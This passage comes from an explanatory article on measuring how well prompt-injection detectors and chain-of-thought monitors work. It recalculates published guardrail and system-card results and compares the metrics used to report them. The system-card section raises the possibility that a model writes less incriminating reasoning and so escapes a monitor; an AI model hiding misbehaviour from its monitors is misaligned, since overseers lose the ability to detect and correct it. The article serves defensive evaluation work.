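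Reviewed alerts don't show which attacks the detector missed. To measure recall, the operator can stage known attacks against a copy of its own agents, with its own tools and documents, and count how many the detector flags. The combined regression lost most of its recall from one benchmark to the other while its FPR stayed nearly the same, and a shadow deployment alone might not have revealed that.

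After launch, the operator should repeat both checks on a schedule and whenever the agents get new tools or the vendor changes the model behind the detector. A new sample of the same size is usually large enough to reveal a meaningful change. If false alarms rise from 100 to 140 between two samples of about 10,000 benign sessions each, the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

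An operator can raise the threshold until the number of alerts is back to normal, but this can also lower recall. Abbasi and colleagues raised it for the subject areas they had left out of training, using 200 unlabelled sessions to set each new threshold. The combined regression's FPR fell from between 0.50 and 0.72 to between 0.22 and 0.31. At a 2% attack rate, however, the recurrent network's recall fell to between 0.12 and 0.27, so analysts would have had a manageable number of alerts but missed at least 73% of the hijacked sessions.

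## What do published evaluations of AI detectors report?

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's actions. In the test sets that included both normal and anomalous items, attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the items. None of the evaluations varied that share, although the formula for expected precision would have let the researchers do so without collecting new data.

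Abbasi and colleagues found the eleven by searching Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv up to September 2026. They included any work that proposed or tested a detector of compromised or anomalous behaviour in agent records, but excluded guardrail benchmarks and defences that rerun the live agent. Unlike a systematic review, their search did not follow a protocol registered in advance, and they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant detectors. We therefore can't infer from the audit how common these practices are across the field.

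Their table also lists the metrics in each evaluation. Eight of the eleven give some form of F1 and seven give precision, but only four give the false positive rate (FPR). Only one entry, for a detector called Praetor, includes intervals. The most common metrics are thus the ones that depend most on the share of attacks in the test set. For example, a weak detector with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 20% would have a precision of 44% on the test set with the smallest share of attacks and 96% on the one with the largest.

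### OpenAI's guardrail

OpenAI's documentation for its prompt injection guardrail has two versions, with different test results. The results in one version come from the 1,000 synthetic samples mentioned earlier, half of them attacks. The guardrail can run on several language models, and for each one OpenAI gives the AUROC, the precision at recalls of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and the recall at an FPR of 1%. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, has a precision of 1.000 at all three recalls and a recall of 0.986 at a 1% FPR.

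OpenAI states the prevalence and the class sizes but gives no confusion counts or intervals. A reader can recover some of the counts. At a recall of 0.95 or more, one false alarm would have lowered the precision to 0.998, so the reported precision of 1.000 means there were no false alarms in the 500 benign samples. The Wilson upper limit on the FPR is then 0.76%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, this range of FPRs is compatible with an expected precision anywhere from 11% to 100%.

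The other version is apparently later, since it describes additional settings. For this version, OpenAI used 949 attacks and 97 benign samples from AgentDojo, plus 537 synthetic attacks. OpenAI must have pooled the two sets, because a precision of 0.9951 at a recall of 0.95 or more is impossible with 949 attacks but fits 1,486 attacks and 7 false alarms. In the pooled set, 94% of the samples are attacks, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.939.

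In the table below, the last three columns are calculated from the published precision and the class sizes, with a recall of 0.95.

| Model | AUROC | Precision in the test | False alarms | FPR (95% Wilson interval) | Expected precision at a 0.1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.9931 | 0.9992 | about 1/97 | 1.0% (0.2% to 5.6%) | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.9865 | 0.9986 | about 2/97 | 2.1% (0.6% to 7.2%) | 4% |
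| GPT-4.1 | 0.9794 | 0.9973 | about 4/97 | 4.1% (1.6% to 10.1%) | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.9536 | 0.9951 | about 7/97 | 7.2% (3.5% to 14.2%) | 1% |

All four precisions are above 99.5%, but the worst model raised about seven times as many false alarms as the best. This ranking is uncertain because there were only 97 benign samples and the intervals overlap heavily.

Recall at a 1% FPR is 0.58 for GPT-5 and exactly zero for the other three models. With 97 benign samples, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 1.03%, so a 1% limit allows none. For those three models, at least one benign sample must have scored as high as the highest-scoring attacks, so no threshold could catch an attack without also raising a false alarm. The default model has a recall of zero at an FPR of 1% but at least 0.95 at about 2%. Neither the zero nor the precision of 0.9986 fairly represents its performance.

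Neither table gives the guardrail's recall or FPR at 0.7, the threshold in OpenAI's example configuration, so an operator using that threshold can't tell from the tables how the guardrail would perform. The 949 AgentDojo attacks are all of the same type, called "important instructions", so they aren't 949 different tests.

Comparing the two tables is not enough to show that the guardrail got worse. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai treats two scores in its own collection of guardrail results as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software.

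### PromptShield and recall at a low FPR

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark and a detector for prompt injection. With rare attacks in mind, they reported recall at four FPRs, the lowest being 0.05%. The table below shows the results for their best version, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last two columns are calculated from its recall and FPR.

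| FPR | Recall | Expected precision at a 1% attack rate | Expected precision at a 0.1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.948 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5% | 0.878 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.653 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 0.05% | 0.475 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

At an attack rate of 0.1%, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 9% to 40%, but the detector then misses 35 of every 100 attacks instead of 5.

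A developer's own figure may be a poor guide to how a detector performs on different data. Meta reported a recall of 71% at a 1% FPR for PromptGuard, the predecessor of the Prompt-Guard-2 model that Biswas tested. In the comparison with other detectors on the PromptShield benchmark, PromptGuard's recall at about the same FPR was 12.8%.

Jacob and colleagues used about 24,000 test items, but their results table gives rates without counts or intervals. If half the items were benign, as in their training data, an FPR of 0.05% would mean six false alarms. The true FPR at that threshold could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.10%, and the expected precision of 0.49 could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.72. Their results at this FPR look noisy. Increasing training data from 5,000 to 20,000 items raised recall at a 1% FPR from 89.6% to 94.8%, but at a 0.05% FPR recall fell from 50.7% to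 47.5%.

They also set the thresholds on the test data and accepted any threshold whose FPR came within 25% of the target. In the paper, they regret using the test data and recommend a separate validation set. Recall at a fixed FPR is now a familiar metric, but it is often reported only at an FPR of 1%, as in OpenAI's tables and the audit's entry for Meta's LlamaFirewall. At that FPR, most alerts are false when attacks are rare, as in the example of the invented detector.

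The FPR also depends on the mix of benign items in the test. In one experiment, Jacob and colleagues set the threshold to give an FPR of 1% on requests from applications. The FPR was then 1.61% on ordinary chats and 1.27% on the two combined, which implies that chats made up about 44% of the benign items. A company that runs a chatbot sees a far higher share of chats and should expect an FPR closer to 1.6%.

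### A monitor in a system card

AI companies also publish results for monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each produced the next turn of every task, using simulated tools. A monitor then read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

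The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above. OpenAI gives the counts, so a reader can calculate Wilson intervals of 0.045% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.107% to 0.169% for Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, unless many of the tasks came from the same few projects. A paired comparison would be better, but it requires the number of tasks on which the monitor flagged both models.

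These are flag rates, though, and OpenAI does not report with them how many flags were correct. It does say that the highest severity level has appeared only as a false positive or in synthetic tests. As with Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic, the low flag rate limits how high the FPR can be, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the models misbehave.

Comparing the two models' flag rates requires knowing the monitor's recall on each, which may differ. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. If the monitor's recall on Astra were half its recall on Sol, 34 flags for Astra would represent as much misbehaviour as 68 for Sol, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. Halving may be too pessimistic for the worst cases, because OpenAI's evaluations suggest that highly destructive actions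 would be detectable even without the chain of thought.

A recall figure on its own is even less informative. According to *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on another OpenAI release, OpenAI reported 84% recall on one test set for a monitor meant to prevent misuse. A reader would also need the number of cases to calculate an interval and the FPR to calculate an expected precision.

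### Accuracy, F1 and the g-mean

Many reports give only a single score. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the invented detector would have an accuracy of 0.990, lower than the 0.999 of a program that flags nothing.

| Score | Invented detector, 20% attacks | Invented detector, 0.1% attacks | Flagging nothing, 0.1% attacks | Flagging everything, 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
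| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.002 |
| g-mean | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0 | 0 |

F1 avoids that problem when attacks are rare, but it has the opposite problem when they are common. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision equal to the prevalence π, and an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which would be 0.97 on OpenAI's pooled samples. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai test on e-mails with injected instructions, one detector had a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78. On a set with 64% attacks, these scores would be no better than flagging everything. On a set with 10% attacks, they would mean an FPR of only about 6%. Readers need the class sizes to tell which case is closer to the truth.

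Researchers who study whether people can monitor a model's reasoning have another objection to F1, which is that it is a poor way to compare models that misbehave at different rates. The blog post *CoT monitorability* gives the example of a monitor that correctly classifies 99% of the bad behaviour and 99% of the good behaviour of five models. For a model that misbehaves 90% of the time, F1 is 0.99. For one that misbehaves 1% of the time, the post gives an F1 of 0.33, although its formula gives 0.66. With either figure, the safest model gets the worst score, even though the monitor works equally well on all five.

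The post recommends the g-mean instead, which is the square root of recall times specificity:

g-mean = √(recall × (1 − FPR))

The g-mean doesn't depend on prevalence, and it is zero for a monitor that flags everything or nothing. That makes it reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor guide for an operator because a percentage point of specificity counts about as much as a percentage point of recall. According to the post, a monitor with a recall of 0.64 and no false alarms has the same g-mean, 0.8, as one with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 20%. On 100,000 sessions with 100 attacks, the first misses 36 attacks, while the second misses 20 and raises 19,980 false alarms.

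Large improvements in the FPR also barely change the g-mean. If the invented detector's FPR fell from 1% to 0.1%, its g-mean would rise only from 0.954 to 0.959, but its expected precision at an attack rate of 0.1% would rise from 8% to 48%.

Some papers report the square of the g-mean, but they don't all calculate it the same way. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies recall by specificity, which would give the invented detector 0.91. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that a planted cue influenced the model's answer. Nobody can be sure of that influence for a single answer, because the model might have given the same answer without the cue. The paper therefore uses a minimum standard for recall, based on the share of cued answers that a useful monitor should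 flag. It also combines two specificities, one from runs with the cue and one from runs without it. Both papers call the result g-mean², so comparing scores requires checking the formula first.

### AUROC and average precision

An ROC curve plots recall against the FPR as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC doesn't change with the attack rate, so it can't show whether most alerts will be false. It also gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%, but when attacks are rare, an operator can use only thresholds with a very low FPR. A detector that caught no attacks until its FPR reached 1%, and all of them after that, would have an AUROC of 0.99. In the PromptShield tests, PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at an FPR of 1% (20.4% against 12.8%). PromptGuard caught more at an FPR of 0.1%, and InjecGuard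 caught more at 0.05%.

Average precision summarizes the curve of precision against recall. When no scores are tied, the tester calculates it by setting the threshold to each attack's score in turn and averaging the resulting precisions. It depends on the share of attacks in the test set. A detector that scores at random has an average precision roughly equal to that share, which ranges from 0.17 to 0.86 across the sets in the audit.

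Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer ROC curves or precision-recall curves when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that precision-recall curves are more informative on such data, because an ROC curve can look excellent while most of the flagged items are false positives. McDermott and colleagues replied in 2024 that rarity alone is no reason to prefer average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve. They based their argument on how average precision and the area under the ROC curve weight mistakes.

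An improved detector might swap a benign session with the attack ranked just below it. With 200 attacks and 800 benign sessions, this raises AUROC by 1/160,000 wherever the pair is in the ranking. Average precision rises by 0.0025 if the pair is at the very top, but by only 0.000012, about 200 times less, if 100 attacks and 100 benign sessions rank above it. Average precision therefore suits an analyst who reviews only the highest-scoring sessions. It suits an operator less well if some kinds of attack always get middling scores, because a developer who maximizes average precision has little reason to improve detection of those attacks.

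Both sides have a point, but for detectors the more practical trouble is that a precision-recall curve drawn from a test with 20% attacks shows the precision at 20%. The tester can fix this by replacing each measured precision with the expected precision at a stated attack rate π:

calibrated average precision = Σ (increase in recall at each threshold) × (expected precision at that threshold and π)

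Abbasi and colleagues use this measure, which they credit to Siblini and colleagues, and also report AUROC because of McDermott's objection. They calculate the measure from every attack in the test. In an earlier version of their study, they discarded attacks until the remaining share was realistic, and one interval at a 2% attack rate was about two and a half times as wide.

Even the calibrated score can mislead someone who has to run a detector at one threshold. The table compares two detectors from the AgentDrift experiments, each with its threshold set to catch 80% of the training attacks.

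| Detector | AUROC | Calibrated average precision at 2% | Recall | FPR | Expected precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 | 0.152 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.769 | 0.173 | 0.083 |

AlignmentCheck has the higher AUROC, but the regression has the higher calibrated average precision. At these thresholds, AlignmentCheck catches slightly fewer attacks but raises far fewer false alarms, so its precision is higher. The regression would be better only for someone who reviews a few of the highest-scoring sessions. Either metric may be useful to a developer comparing many detectors, but an operator needs the recall and FPR at a threshold they could use to choose one.

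### The invented test in full

A complete report of the invented test fits in one table.

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Finished agent session, scored once | |
| Threshold | Fixed before the test | |
| Attack sessions | 200: 184 flagged (TP), 16 missed (FN) | |
| Benign sessions | 800: 8 flagged (FP), 792 not flagged (TN) | |
| Recall | 184/200 = 0.920 | 0.874 to 0.950 (Wilson) |
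| False positive rate | 8/800 = 0.0100 | 0.0051 to 0.0196 (Wilson) |
| Precision at 20% prevalence | 184/192 = 0.958 | 0.920 to 0.979 (Wilson) |
| Expected precision at a 1% attack rate | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.65 (logit) |
| Expected precision at a 0.1% attack rate | 0.084 | 0.044 to 0.155 (logit) |

Readers can use the same counts to calculate precision at other attack rates. At 0.5%, for example, the expected precision is 0.32, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.48.
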